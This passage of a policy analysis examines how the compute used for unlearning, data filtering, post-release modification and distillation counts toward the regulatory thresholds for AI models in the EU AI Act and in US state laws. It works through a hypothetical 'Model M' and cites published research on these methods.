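| Full retraining | 30 trillion | 7.2 × 10^25 | 100% | 12 weeks | 1.44 × 10^26 |

The compute used for unlearning spans five orders of magnitude. The short pass could push a model over a threshold only if the model were already within a thousandth of 1% of it. UNDO takes as much compute as the reinforcement learning in the earlier example, and if all of it counts, Model M's total is just above 10^26 FLOP. If the teacher's forward passes aren't counted, the total is 9.36 × 10^25 FLOP.

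The last total in the table may overstate the legal count. A retrained model contains none of the old parameters, so a regulator could well treat it as a new model and count only the 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP used to retrain it. Retraining, the method that uses the most compute, would then add nothing to the count.

### How long the removal lasts

A little further training often reverses a short unlearning pass. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, removed biology from 254-million-parameter models trained on English Wikipedia. They then fine-tuned each model on equal parts of biology and other text until its loss on biology matched that of an untreated model. After RMU, this took 50 steps and 13 million tokens of biology, about a tenth of the biology text in the original training data. A model pre-trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or earth science needed 350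 steps and 92 million tokens.

Other tests have produced similar results. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites an evaluation in which further training recovered more than 88% of the knowledge that leading methods were supposed to have removed. According to *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless text that doesn't cover the forbidden subject can be enough to restore the knowledge, so a company that adapts a model for customer service could undo its unlearning by accident.

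*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, offers an explanation for why NPO's effect is easy to reverse. The method leaves the parameters at a sharp minimum, where its objective is satisfied but small changes are enough to undo the unlearning. Some newer methods look for a flatter region, where small changes matter less. Lee and colleagues tested one of these, sharpness-aware minimisation, and found that it also lost much of its effect when they fine-tuned for longer.

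UNDO resisted relearning better, and its durability increased with the compute used. At the strongest setting, its models resisted relearning as well as models retrained on perfectly filtered data, for a reported 60–80% of the compute. But Lee and colleagues measured compute in training steps, and each distillation step includes a forward pass by the teacher that ordinary training doesn't need. In their arithmetic experiments, where both kinds of step used the same batch size, 60–80% of the steps comes to 80–107% of the operations. At the upper end, UNDO would save no compute. The distillation batches in their language experiments were smaller, so UNDO may have saved compute there.

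These experiments used models of 100 million and 300 million parameters. The results were weaker for Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. Lee and colleagues had enough compute to distil it on only 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the number used in its pre-training. With α at 0.6, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 55% to 25%, the score expected from guessing. They settled for an α of 0.25, which gave a score of 49%. UNDO still made relearning slower, but methods that need less compute offered a similar balance between durable removal and general ability. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of distillation. If they are right, Model M's developer could not get UNDO's full benefit from a short run.

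### Keeping knowledge out during pre-training

A developer who plans ahead can filter the pre-training data so that the model never sees most of the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biological weapons, with models of 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens. Their program searched every document for 6,178 technical terms. Documents with two or more of these terms, about 8% of the main dataset, went to a small language model that checked them for dangerous content. A stricter version discarded all of these documents without the second check.

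The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of papers about dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times what earlier post-training safeguards could withstand. When they fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology stayed the same, while circuit breaking, a method that disrupts activations much as RMU does, quickly stopped working. However, the filtered models did use dangerous information when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so a filtered model that can search the web may still give dangerous help.

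The filtering took 2.62 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.83% of the compute used for training. This excludes the keyword search, which ran on ordinary processors. The training figure includes recomputed activations, which the Commission does not count. Without them, the share is about 1.2%.

Filtering would take a far smaller share of Model M's pre-training compute. About 70% of the filtering compute went into preparing examples and training the classifier, which a developer has to do only once. The rest depends on the amount of text to check, not on the size of the model being trained. The same filter on 30 trillion tokens would take about 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.006% of Model M's pre-training compute. That is about seven times the compute of the short unlearning pass, but the removal is much more durable. A developer of such a large model might want a more accurate classifier that uses more compute. Shilov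 and colleagues cite evidence that the number of harmful documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow, so the same few mistakes by a filter could matter even in a huge dataset.

Filtering individual tokens out of training data may work better than discarding whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. With token filtering, their largest model did no better on medical text than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute, compared with about one-thirtieth for document filtering. Both methods became more effective as the models grew, and running the filtering classifiers took a small fraction of the pre-training compute.

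*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes models pre-trained from scratch on data from which material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had been filtered out. The models' score on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%, measured against random guessing, and they kept their useful abilities. Filtering takes little compute, but a 33% drop leaves much of the harmful capability in place, so filtering does not guarantee thorough removal.

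Filtering becomes more expensive when a developer wants several versions of a model, because each version needs its own training run. Anthropic gives the example of one version that can discuss advanced virology with a vetted laboratory and another that cannot. It considers two separate runs too expensive for the largest models. Five filtered versions of Model M would take 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

Developers can avoid the extra runs by confining the sensitive knowledge to a removable part of the model. Shilov and colleagues reserved a few of the model's components for biology and let articles labelled as biology update only those. They then set the reserved parameters to zero. The resulting model resisted relearning for 350 steps, as long as the strictly filtered model did. But an ordinary model could have reached the same loss on general text with 5–6% less compute. A compute count would miss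 this inefficiency if the developer kept the training run the same length and accepted a slightly worse model.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a small module for each sensitive subject and can switch each module on or off separately. One training run produced the equivalent of five filtered models, using a fifth of the compute needed to train all five. The method performed much like filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and it was harder to undo than unlearning after training. But their relearning test used only about half a million tokens per subject, compared with the 305 million in O'Brien and colleagues' test.

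### What reported costs leave out

Many unlearning papers report time or memory, which are hard to convert into FLOP. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026), which removes outdated programming commands from models, reports an average of 11.66 hours for DPO and 3.97 hours for the fastest method. In *ICU-Bench*, one pass through a task took 20 seconds with gradient ascent, 300 seconds with gradient ascent plus a retain set, and 831 seconds with NPO. NPO also runs a frozen copy of the model, which should add only about a third to the operations if the last two methods read the same text, but NPO took 2.8 times as long.

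Published compute figures also tend to cover only the run that worked. Unlearning can be very sensitive to the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update. When Lee and colleagues used gradient difference to remove multiplication and division from a small model, its accuracy on them was 83% with a learning rate of 7 × 10^-6 and 1.5% with 8 × 10^-6. They tried eight learning rates for each of three methods on two tasks, a total of 48 runs, and used six of the resulting models. For Model M, 48 attempts at the short pass would take 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.04% of pre-training compute. But a second UNDO attempt at 9 trillion tokens would bring the model's total to 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, if the failed attempt counted.

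Testing can take more compute than the short pass itself, because the developer has to try to reverse the removal to find out whether it lasts. Fine-tuning Model M on 305 million tokens, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their models, would take 7.3 × 10^20 FLOP. They ran this attack four times on each model, and Lee and colleagues repeated theirs at ten learning rates. The Commission would probably treat such tests as diagnostic work and leave them out of the count.

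Some methods need extra computation before or during the pass. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) breaks down the compute used by several, including some that first estimate which parameters matter most for the forget set. That estimate can require a separate gradient for every example and take more compute than the unlearning that follows. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) begins by fine-tuning a disposable copy of the model on the forget set to see which parts of the network respond. O'Brien and colleagues tested a version of circuit breaking that takes four steps before every update to search for a way to bring back the unwanted behaviour. If each of those steps needs a forward pass and a partial backward pass, they add about 16P per token to the 8P of an ordinary pass with a frozen copy. Even at 24P per token, unlearning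 on 200 million tokens would take only 0.003% as much compute as Model M's pre-training.

A developer can also move most of the compute for unlearning from training to the generation of answers. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) leaves the main model unchanged and uses two small helper models to adjust its outputs as it generates them. If each helper is a tenth of the main model's size, every answer takes about 20% more compute. For Model M, that would mean two helpers of 40 billion parameters each. Their training might count towards a threshold, but the extra compute for each answer would not, however many people used the model.

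## Whether unlearning and other risk-reducing passes should be exempt

If the compute for removing dangerous knowledge counts toward a threshold, a developer can bring a model under a law by making it safer. Casper and colleagues want developers to count almost everything, but they would let a developer leave out work it does only to reduce risks to society, as long as that work doesn't also make the model more capable. Their examples are filtering child sexual abuse material out of training data, fine-tuning a model to refuse criminal requests, and testing it for national security risks.

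The developer would have to show, in a report that an auditor could check, that each exempted activity reduces risk and does not also raise capability. Casper and colleagues ask for both because few activities only reduce risk or only raise capability, and because "safetywashing" (presenting capability gains as safety progress) is common.

### When the exemption would matter

For most unlearning, an exemption would make no practical difference. The short pass in the previous section adds about 0.0009% to Model M's pre-training compute. If that would push the model over the threshold, the developer could offset it by cutting 270 million of the 30 trillion pre-training tokens.

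Some unlearning methods use much more compute. UNDO, which damages a model's parameters and then repairs them by distillation, takes about 40% as much compute as Model M's pre-training. If UNDO counts, it could take any similar model with more than 7.1 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training over the American threshold of 10^26. A developer planning a pre-training run of 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP would have to shorten it by more than a quarter to use UNDO and stay under the threshold. The methods that use the most compute also tend to remove knowledge most durably. The best argument for an exemption is therefore that counting them gives developers near the threshold a reason to choose a pass that a little fine-tuning can reverse.

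How much counting an unlearning pass would deter developers depends on the consequences of crossing the threshold. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of about $7 million per 10^25 FLOP, UNDO would cost Model M's developer about $20 million. A company willing to spend that much on unlearning may not mind also publishing a safety framework, although it might still want to avoid the legal exposure. Counting the pass does not deter developers whose models are already over the threshold, so an EU exemption would not affect Model M's developer.

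### How developers could misuse it

An auditor can more easily check how many tokens a developer trained on than why the developer trained on them. Developers often teach a model to refuse dangerous requests in the same round of reinforcement learning that teaches it to be helpful. The two aims also overlap. A model that refuses to help with a poisoning but still explains which household chemicals are unsafe to mix is both safer and more useful.

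When a model's total is close to a threshold, exempting even a small share of its compute can put it below. Model M's reinforcement learning takes 2.88 × 10^25 FLOP when all of it is counted, which brings the model's total to 1.008 × 10^26. If the developer labels 3% of that reinforcement learning as safety training and excludes it, the total falls to 9.99 × 10^25 and Model M is no longer a frontier model. To contest the label, an auditor would have to examine the tasks behind 216 billion tokens.

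Unlearning methods have the best claim to an exemption, but they are also the easiest to misuse, because developers have more room to relabel ordinary training as unlearning than as refusal training. Many methods train on a retain set to protect the model's other abilities, and that part of the pass is ordinary training. A developer could pair 200 million tokens of virology with 5 trillion tokens of new general text and call the whole pass unlearning. It would use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly all of it for training that could improve the model. UNDO has the same weakness because its repair stage runs over trillions of tokens, and a developer who used a better teacher for that stage could end up with a stronger model than it started with.

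Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This might expose a developer who hid trillions of tokens of training in an exempt pass, but it would not expose one who mislabelled 3% of its reinforcement learning, which is less than 1% of the model's total compute and far too little to show up in test scores.

### Purpose, effect or type of operation

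A rule could base the exemption on the developer's purpose, on the measured effect on the model, or on the type of operation.

Casper and colleagues' principle requires the developer to have meant to reduce risks to society, and it adds a condition about effect. Recital 111 of the AI Act also uses purpose, but to describe which compute counts, namely compute for activities intended to enhance capabilities. Work done for any other reason, such as obeying a court order, falls outside that description whether or not it makes society safer.

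An effect test compares the model's scores before and after the pass, and exempts the pass if they haven't risen by more than normal variation. The "before" scores must come from the model as it was before the whole procedure, because UNDO's repair stage greatly improves the damaged copy but, if the developer uses it honestly, leaves the model no better than the original. The test also needs separate scores for each subject. Otherwise, a developer could add programming skills while removing virology knowledge, and the average would stay flat. The main drawback is that the developer learns the result only after the pass, but has to estimate the model's total compute before training starts.

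Erben and colleagues propose an operation test. They presume that any computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the final deployed model adds to its capabilities. In unclear cases, computation counts if it either updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. They also count distillation in which a teacher supplies its probabilities for each token, so UNDO's teacher would probably count along with its student. A developer can apply the test to its plans before training and to its training logs afterwards. But the test does not take risk into account, so unlearning counts like any other training.

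Refusal training is the hardest case for a purpose test because the developer would have to separate it from helpfulness training. It leaves the model's knowledge in place and changes only when the model provides it, so scores on knowledge tests should stay about the same. Scores for following instructions could rise, however, and refusal training would then fail an effect test.

Unlearning hazardous knowledge fits Casper and colleagues' principle best. Its purpose is clear, and general scores should stay level or fall unless the retain set contains new material. The justification also requires showing that the pass reduces risk, which is harder. Researchers often rely on the WMDP benchmark, but Bogen and colleagues point out that its multiple-choice format cannot show whether a model can still reason about an unlearned subject when a user supplies the missing facts in the prompt.

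Deleting personal data protects one person, and it is unclear whether that reduces a risk to society. Under the EU's data protection law, people can ask companies to erase their data, though lawyers still debate how far this right extends to trained models. Bogen and colleagues note that a deletion request may have nothing to do with the model's outputs. If the complaint is that the company used the data without consent, removing the data from training may be enough, even if the model can still infer the same facts from data about similar people. In other cases, hiding the information may be enough. In 2019, for example, the EU's Court of Justice required Google to keep certain results out of its European search pages, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. A developer that hides data with an output filter adds nothing to its training compute, while one that retrains Model M without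 the data uses another 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Removing one person's data has no measurable effect on capability either way. It would be strange for a state to require the deletion under its privacy law and then count the compute toward the threshold in its AI law.

Removing copyrighted text protects the copyright owner, and protects the developer from a lawsuit. Under Casper and colleagues' wording, it would probably count. An effect test would usually exempt it, unless the developer replaced a set of novels with better textbooks. The developer would also struggle to prove that the removal worked, because in American law an output can infringe if it is "substantially similar" to a protected work, and no program can reliably measure that. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw something very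 like Mickey Mouse, because the licensed pictures include people's own photographs of the character.

| Pass | Purpose: reduce risk to society | Purpose: anything except enhancing capability | Effect: no gain in scores | Operation: no parameter updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal training | Exempt if separable from other training | Exempt if separable from other training | Depends on the tests chosen | Counted |
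| Unlearning hazardous knowledge | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt unless the retain set adds ability | Counted |
| Deleting personal data | Unclear | Exempt | Exempt | Counted if done by training |
| Removing copyrighted text | Probably counted | Exempt | Usually exempt | Counted if done by training |

The operation test favours developers who keep their models on their own servers. They can put a filter between the model and its users, which adds nothing to the count because it updates no parameters. Developers who publish a model's parameters can't rely on a filter, because anyone who downloads the parameters can run the model without it. These developers have to change the training data or the parameters instead.

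Of these tests, the effect test comes closest to the reason for having a threshold, since legislators care about compute mainly as a sign of capability. But running it for every short pass would waste effort, and a rule could ignore those passes on size alone. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together use less than 20% of total compute, unless the regulator asks for it. They rounded this up from about 18%, roughly the average gap between the geometric mean of the two standard compute estimates and either estimate alone.

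A much lower limit would be enough for unlearning. A limit of 0.1% of pre-training compute would be more than a hundred times what Model M's short pass used, and developers would gain little by relabelling other work as unlearning. The effect test would then apply only to large passes such as UNDO. A developer spending $20 million on such a pass will probably evaluate the model before and after it anyway.

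### Recital 111 and the guidelines

EU law has no explicit exemption for risk reduction, so whether an unlearning pass counts toward the threshold depends on which text a provider reads. Suppose a model has a tenth of Model M's parameters and has used 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its provider then uses UNDO on 9 trillion tokens to remove knowledge of pathogens. The student's forward and backward passes alone take 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which would put the model over the threshold if counted.

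Under recital 111, the provider can argue that the total is still 9 × 10^24, because the recital covers activities "intended to enhance" the model's capabilities and this pass was meant to remove one. The reason for the threshold also supports this reading. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, the legislators chose compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", and counting compute that removes a capability makes the approximation worse.

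However, according to the recital, the total "includes" compute for capability-enhancing activities, so it may also include other compute. Article 51 itself refers to all the computation used for the model's training, and UNDO is training in the ordinary technical sense.

The European Commission comes closer to a clear answer in its guidelines, where it tells providers to include "any compute directly contributing to parameter updates". Under that wording, the total is 1.12 × 10^25, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider's best reply is that this sentence begins with "in particular" and follows a general rule about compute that contributes to capabilities. On this reading, parameter updates would count only as an example of such compute, and an update that removes an ability would not qualify. The list of exclusions does not settle the matter, because it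 only gives examples, and none of them is training that reduces risk.

An earlier draft of the guidelines was more favorable to exempting unlearning. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose models, published it for comment in April 2025. *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) told providers to count activities that were part of training, or fed directly into it, and were intended to enhance the model's capabilities. An unlearning pass meets the first condition but not the second. The draft also named reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example of training that counts, so a provider who used it to teach refusals would have had trouble excluding that compute.

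In the final text, the Commission quotes the recital but no longer makes intention part of its own rule, and it does not explain why in the annex. The wording about parameter updates closely resembles Erben and colleagues' presumption, and the Commission acknowledges advice from the group of experts that produced their study. Erben and colleagues preferred to include compute by default because training methods change too fast for a regulator to list them all. If the Commission took the wording from them, it was probably thinking about new ways of adding capability and may not have considered unlearning.

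A court would give the recital more weight than the guidelines, but the Commission decides whom to investigate, so a cautious provider would count the pass.

### Passes after release

Timing makes the conflict worse, because the Commission counts training that a provider does after release, while the recital covers only compute used "prior to deployment". A provider often can't plan when it will have to remove something from a model, as it can with training for new abilities, because deletion requests, lost lawsuits and newly discovered misuse mostly come after release.

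If the provider in the example released its model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and learned a year later that the model gave useful advice about pathogens, the compute used for the durable fix would make it the provider of a model with systemic risk. A short pass or an output filter would not, so the provider would have an incentive to choose one of these instead, although either would probably be easier to defeat. The Commission could remove this incentive by adding post-release mitigation to its list of exclusions, but it would then have to decide whether to recognise mitigation by its purpose or its effect, and it would face the same problems with each test as before.

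### Mitigations and the systemic-risk class

A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can still ask the Commission not to treat it as a model with systemic risk. The provider can try to show that the model lacks "high-impact capabilities", which the AI Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Alternatively, it can argue that the model has such capabilities but poses no systemic risk. The Commission states in its guidelines that mitigations, whether in place or planned, are not suitable grounds for the second argument, because the model still poses risks that the provider must keep assessing and reducing.

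The reasoning is sound because, if unlearning removed a model from the class, its provider would no longer have a duty to check that the knowledge stayed out. The provider can still use unlearning to meet its duty to reduce systemic risks. Its obligations continue while the Commission considers the provider's arguments.

A provider might try to present unlearning as evidence about capabilities instead. The Commission asks providers who do this for measured or forecast benchmark results, and advises them to describe the model's training techniques and how they selected its data. But a model that has lost its knowledge of virology and still programs as well as the leading models on the market has high-impact capabilities. Removing all such capabilities would take so much unlearning that few customers would want the model.

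The boundary between a mitigation and a missing capability is less clear for a model that never saw the dangerous material. A provider that filtered the pre-training data could say the model lacks the capability, whereas removing the same knowledge afterwards is more obviously a mitigation. The guidelines don't cover this difference. If the Commission accepts a provider's arguments, the provider must notify it again when the facts behind the decision change substantially, which would presumably include discovering that the model had relearned the subject.

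The American state laws use only compute as their test and have no procedure comparable to the EU's, so how unlearning is counted matters more under those laws.

### Whether unlearning should lower the count

An exemption would leave the count where it was before the pass. Some might want to go further and reduce the count, on the grounds that it now overstates how much the model has learned. The obvious amount to subtract is the compute the developer used to train the model on the removed material. If Model M's pre-training data included a billion tokens of virology, training on them took 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or only 0.003% of the total.

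A regulator could instead subtract compute according to how much ability the model lost. If unlearning worked as well on Model M as token filtering did on Rathi and Radford's largest model, Model M's grasp of the forbidden subject would match that of a model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute, or about 10^22 FLOP. But a general threshold covers all of a model's abilities, and unlearning would not change Model M's skill at finding software flaws, for example.

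Both calculations assume that the knowledge is gone, and Bogen and colleagues give several reasons to doubt it. Developers can't delete a document from a trained model as they can from a dataset. The model's knowledge of a subject also comes from material that nobody would think to remove. Someone could derive the formulas of toxic molecules from a high-school chemistry course, and removing all of that chemistry would ruin the model for many legitimate uses. Even if the information were removed, a user could supply it in the prompt.

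Even if unlearning removed the targeted knowledge completely, the model's danger would still depend partly on what the user already knows. In one of Bogen and colleagues' examples, a user has a recipe for a toxic molecule from another source and asks the model to explain the steps that are hard to follow. In another, the user lacks only the details of a single chemical reaction, which are harmless on their own. Unlearning aimed at the recipe would not stop the model from helping either user.

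Bogen and colleagues conclude that judges and regulators should expect reasonable efforts from developers, not perfect results. That standard suits a safety duty, where a regulator can examine what a developer did and how well it worked, but not a compute count, which has to be a single number. Letting unlearning lower the count would also be easy to exploit. Suppose unlearning took Model M's total from just above 10^26 FLOP to just below it. Restoring the knowledge by fine-tuning on 305 million tokens would take 7.3 × 10^20 FLOP, which could well be too little to bring the total back over the threshold.

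## Models built from other models

One company may remove knowledge from a model and another may restore it. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone with enough chips can train the model further. A developer that keeps the parameters private can still use the model to teach another model. Each law then needs a starting point for the new model's compute count, which could be the first pre-training run or the new company's own work.

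### The EU's one-third criterion

Recital 97 of the AI Act states that people may modify or fine-tune a general-purpose model into a new one. The Act doesn't specify when a modifier becomes the new model's provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, downstream modifiers become providers only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

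If the modifier updates every parameter by ordinary fine-tuning, using a third of the original training compute means training on a third as many tokens. Model M's developer trained it on 30 trillion tokens, so another company could fine-tune it on 10 trillion without becoming a provider. The European Commission describes modifications above this threshold as exceptional in its general FAQ.

If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute the threshold for the model's class. The limit is then a third of 10^25 FLOP (3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 (3.3 × 10^22) for any other. This fallback is nearly always stricter than the real limit, because most models in each class used more compute than the class threshold. For Model M, the limit drops from 2.4 × 10^25 to 3.3 × 10^24. When a developer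 keeps its training compute secret, companies building on its model are therefore more likely to become providers.

The European Commission says it chose a relative limit because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one, so a fixed limit would treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size. This reasoning works if modifiers use the same method, but compute per token also depends on the method. A company that freezes most of Model M's weights uses about 4P FLOP per token, where P is the number of parameters, and can train on 15 trillion tokens before it reaches the one-third limit. A company that uses reinforcement learning at 10P FLOP per token reaches the limit after 6 trillion.

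The Commission's two definitions of training compute also lead to unequal treatment, because generating rollouts probably counts for a model with systemic risk but not for other models. Two companies could apply the same reinforcement learning, one to a large model and the other to a small one, each using the same share of the original model's training compute, and end up with different legal status.

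A modifier above the threshold has limited duties if the original model poses no systemic risk. It must document its changes and the new training data, and its copyright policy and public data summary need to cover only the data it used. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU. If the original model poses systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The modifier then takes on the full duties for systemic risk, starting with notifying the Commission.

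The Commission expects modifications of this size to change a model significantly and in ways the original provider could not reasonably foresee, but it cites no experiments to support the figure of a third. Much smaller runs can matter, such as R1-Zero's reinforcement learning or the brief fine-tuning that can reverse unlearning, but neither would make a modifier a provider under the criterion. The Commission's reasoning implies that the original provider should foresee such changes and allow for them in its risk assessment.

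### Model M in another company's hands

California's legislature tried to set a fixed limit in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. As Pistillo and Villalobos describe it, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model. A smaller run would have produced only a "covered model derivative".

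The bill's limit of 3 × 10^25 operations is 30% of the original compute for a model at exactly 10^26, close to the EU's third, but only 3% for a model at 10^27. As models grew, the bill would therefore have covered modifications that were smaller relative to the original model, while the EU's limit grows with the model. At Heim and Koessler's prices, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $21 million, so the bill's $10 million condition would have mattered only once compute prices had fallen by more than half.

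Suppose Model M's developer publishes it straight after pre-training, and another company then gives it the reinforcement learning described earlier. That training takes 2.88 × 10^25 FLOP counting everything, 2.30 × 10^25 without the reference model, and 1.73 × 10^25 counting only the updates.

| Rule | Limit for the new pass (FLOP) | Everything | Without the reference model | Updates only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
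| EU, original compute known | 2.4 × 10^25 | Over | Under | Under |
| EU, original compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | Over | Over | Over |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 3 × 10^25 | Under | Under | Under |
| Pistillo and Villalobos's 15% | 1.08 × 10^25 | Over | Over | Over |
| California, New York and Illinois | 2.8 × 10^25 | Over | Under | Under |

Under the EU's main criterion, the company becomes a provider only if the reference model's pass counts. SB 1047 would not have covered the pass even if it had been larger, because Model M was below 10^26 and so was never a covered model.

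The three state laws have no separate limit for modifiers. They add the developer's own modifications to the original training run, so the company starts with Model M's 7.2 × 10^25 and needs another 2.8 × 10^25 to pass the threshold. With everything included, its total is 1.008 × 10^26, which makes it a frontier developer even though it supplied less than 30% of the compute.

The same wording could affect much smaller companies. If a developer published a model that was above 10^26, a start-up that fine-tuned it for a few hours would have to count the whole total as its own. The start-up's main defence would be that the fine-tuning was not a "material" modification.

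The EU's criterion has the opposite problem with models just below 10^25 FLOP. A company might take a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and add 2 × 10^24. The Commission's annex counts the compute behind reused weights, so the new model's total is 1.1 × 10^25. But the company is not a provider, because it added only 22% of the original compute, and the original provider did none of the extra training. Apparently nobody has to notify the Commission, although the original provider would have had to if it had done the extra training itself.

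### Cursor's Composer models

The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications might then meet its criterion. Cursor's Composer 2, from March 2026, seems to meet it easily. Cursor built it from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has 32 billion active parameters. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pre-training on mostly code, followed by a short fine-tuning phase and large-scale reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

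Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor therefore added about three times the original compute, or nine times the EU limit. Even if Robinson meant chip time and Cursor's chips did half as many operations per hour as Moonshot's, Cursor would still have added one and a half times the original compute. For Composer 2.5, Cursor says its own share was 85%.

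The shares also indicate how much training the base would need for the total to pass 10^25 FLOP. At 6 FLOP per active parameter, pre-training Kimi took about 1.9 × 10^11 FLOP per token. If that pre-training is a quarter of Composer 2's compute, the total passes 10^25 FLOP if Kimi was trained on more than about 13 trillion tokens. For Composer 2.5, about 8 trillion would be enough. Xiaomi used 30 trillion for a model with slightly more active parameters, so both Composer models could plausibly be above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

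Cursor would have difficulty arguing that Composer 2 is too specialized in programming to be a general-purpose model. The Commission gives examples of models that use more than 10^23 FLOP but fall outside the rules, and those models can do only one narrow task, such as transcribing speech. Cursor lists answering questions, writing plans and monitoring long-running jobs among Composer 2's uses.

eWeek reports that Cursor did not mention Kimi, the base model for Composer 2, at launch and confirmed its role after users spotted references to it. A regulator could easily have taken Composer 2 for Cursor's own work and left out a quarter of its compute.

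### Several modifications in a row

A modifier could stay below the one-third limit by splitting one long run into shorter ones. Three runs of 10^25 FLOP on Model M total 3 × 10^25, which is above the EU limit of 2.4 × 10^25, but each run is below it. The Commission's guidelines refer to the compute "used for the modification" and don't specify whether successive runs by a modifier count as one modification. Pistillo and Villalobos avoid this problem in their 15% proposal by counting fine-tuning "in one instance or in the aggregate".

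Adding the runs together fits the Commission's purpose better, because the Commission is concerned with how much the modified model differs from the original. Testing each run alone would also be useless for some current methods. Cursor, for example, describes training Composer on feedback from real users and releasing improved checkpoints several times a day. No single update of that kind could come near a third of the original compute, however much the model changed over a year.

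Training on live use creates another counting problem, because the forward passes that answer Composer's customers also produce training data. Answering users doesn't normally count as training compute, but generating private training data counts toward the EU's cumulative total. The guidelines don't cover computation that does both. Counting every answer could greatly inflate a popular model's total, but counting none would omit the rollouts the method depends on.

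Compute is harder to add up across parallel versions of a model than across consecutive ones. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* states that the model builds on the same open checkpoint as Composer 2. If Cursor started again from that checkpoint, Composer 2.5 contains none of Composer 2's parameter updates, and there is little reason to add the two together. If Cursor continued from Composer 2, the compute used for Composer 2 belongs in the total. Cursor is far above the one-third threshold either way, but a company with two runs of 20% each would be a provider only if the runs were added together.

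When several companies modify a model in turn, its total compute can more than double without making any of them a provider. If three companies each add 30% to the compute behind the version they receive, Model M's total rises from 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP to 9.4 × 10^25, then 1.22 × 10^26, then 1.58 × 10^26. Each company stays below the one-third limit because that limit is based on the compute behind the version it receives, including any earlier companies' additions.

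Measuring everything against the first model would close this gap but create other problems. The second company would be over the limit, and a fourth that added almost nothing would have the work of the first three counted toward its total. It might not know about that work, since, as Casper and colleagues point out, records of where open models come from are inconsistent. The American state laws seem to exclude the work of companies in between, since they mention only the original training run and the developer's own modifications.

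A regulator could instead measure the change in the model's behaviour. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's research centre, discusses comparing the two models' capability profiles or their answers to individual questions, and using proxies such as fine-tuning compute and data. A direct comparison with Model M would detect gradual change without anyone having to reconstruct each run's compute. But it wouldn't identify which company caused the change, and every small modifier would need to run the tests or show that it was exempt.

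### The teacher's compute

In distillation, the student model can start from random parameters, so a rule that counts the compute used to produce reused weights does not count the teacher's compute. Epoch AI divides the compute behind a distilled model into three parts: training the teacher, running it to produce the probabilities that the student imitates, and training the student. It notes that current policies typically count only the student's training.

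Model M could teach a student with 40 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens.

| What counts | Calculation | Added FLOP | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training the student | 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) | 3.6 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| Running the teacher | 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.56 × 10^25 |
| Training the teacher | Model M's pre-training | 7.2 × 10^25 | 8.76 × 10^25 |

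Running the teacher takes more than three times as much compute as training the student, because the teacher is ten times larger. The student exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 only if that compute counts. The European Commission excludes the teacher's training but not its forward passes. Those passes probably count under its rule on private synthetic data, if the teacher's probabilities are data. A provider who read the rule as covering only generated text would leave them out and report 3.6 × 10^24.

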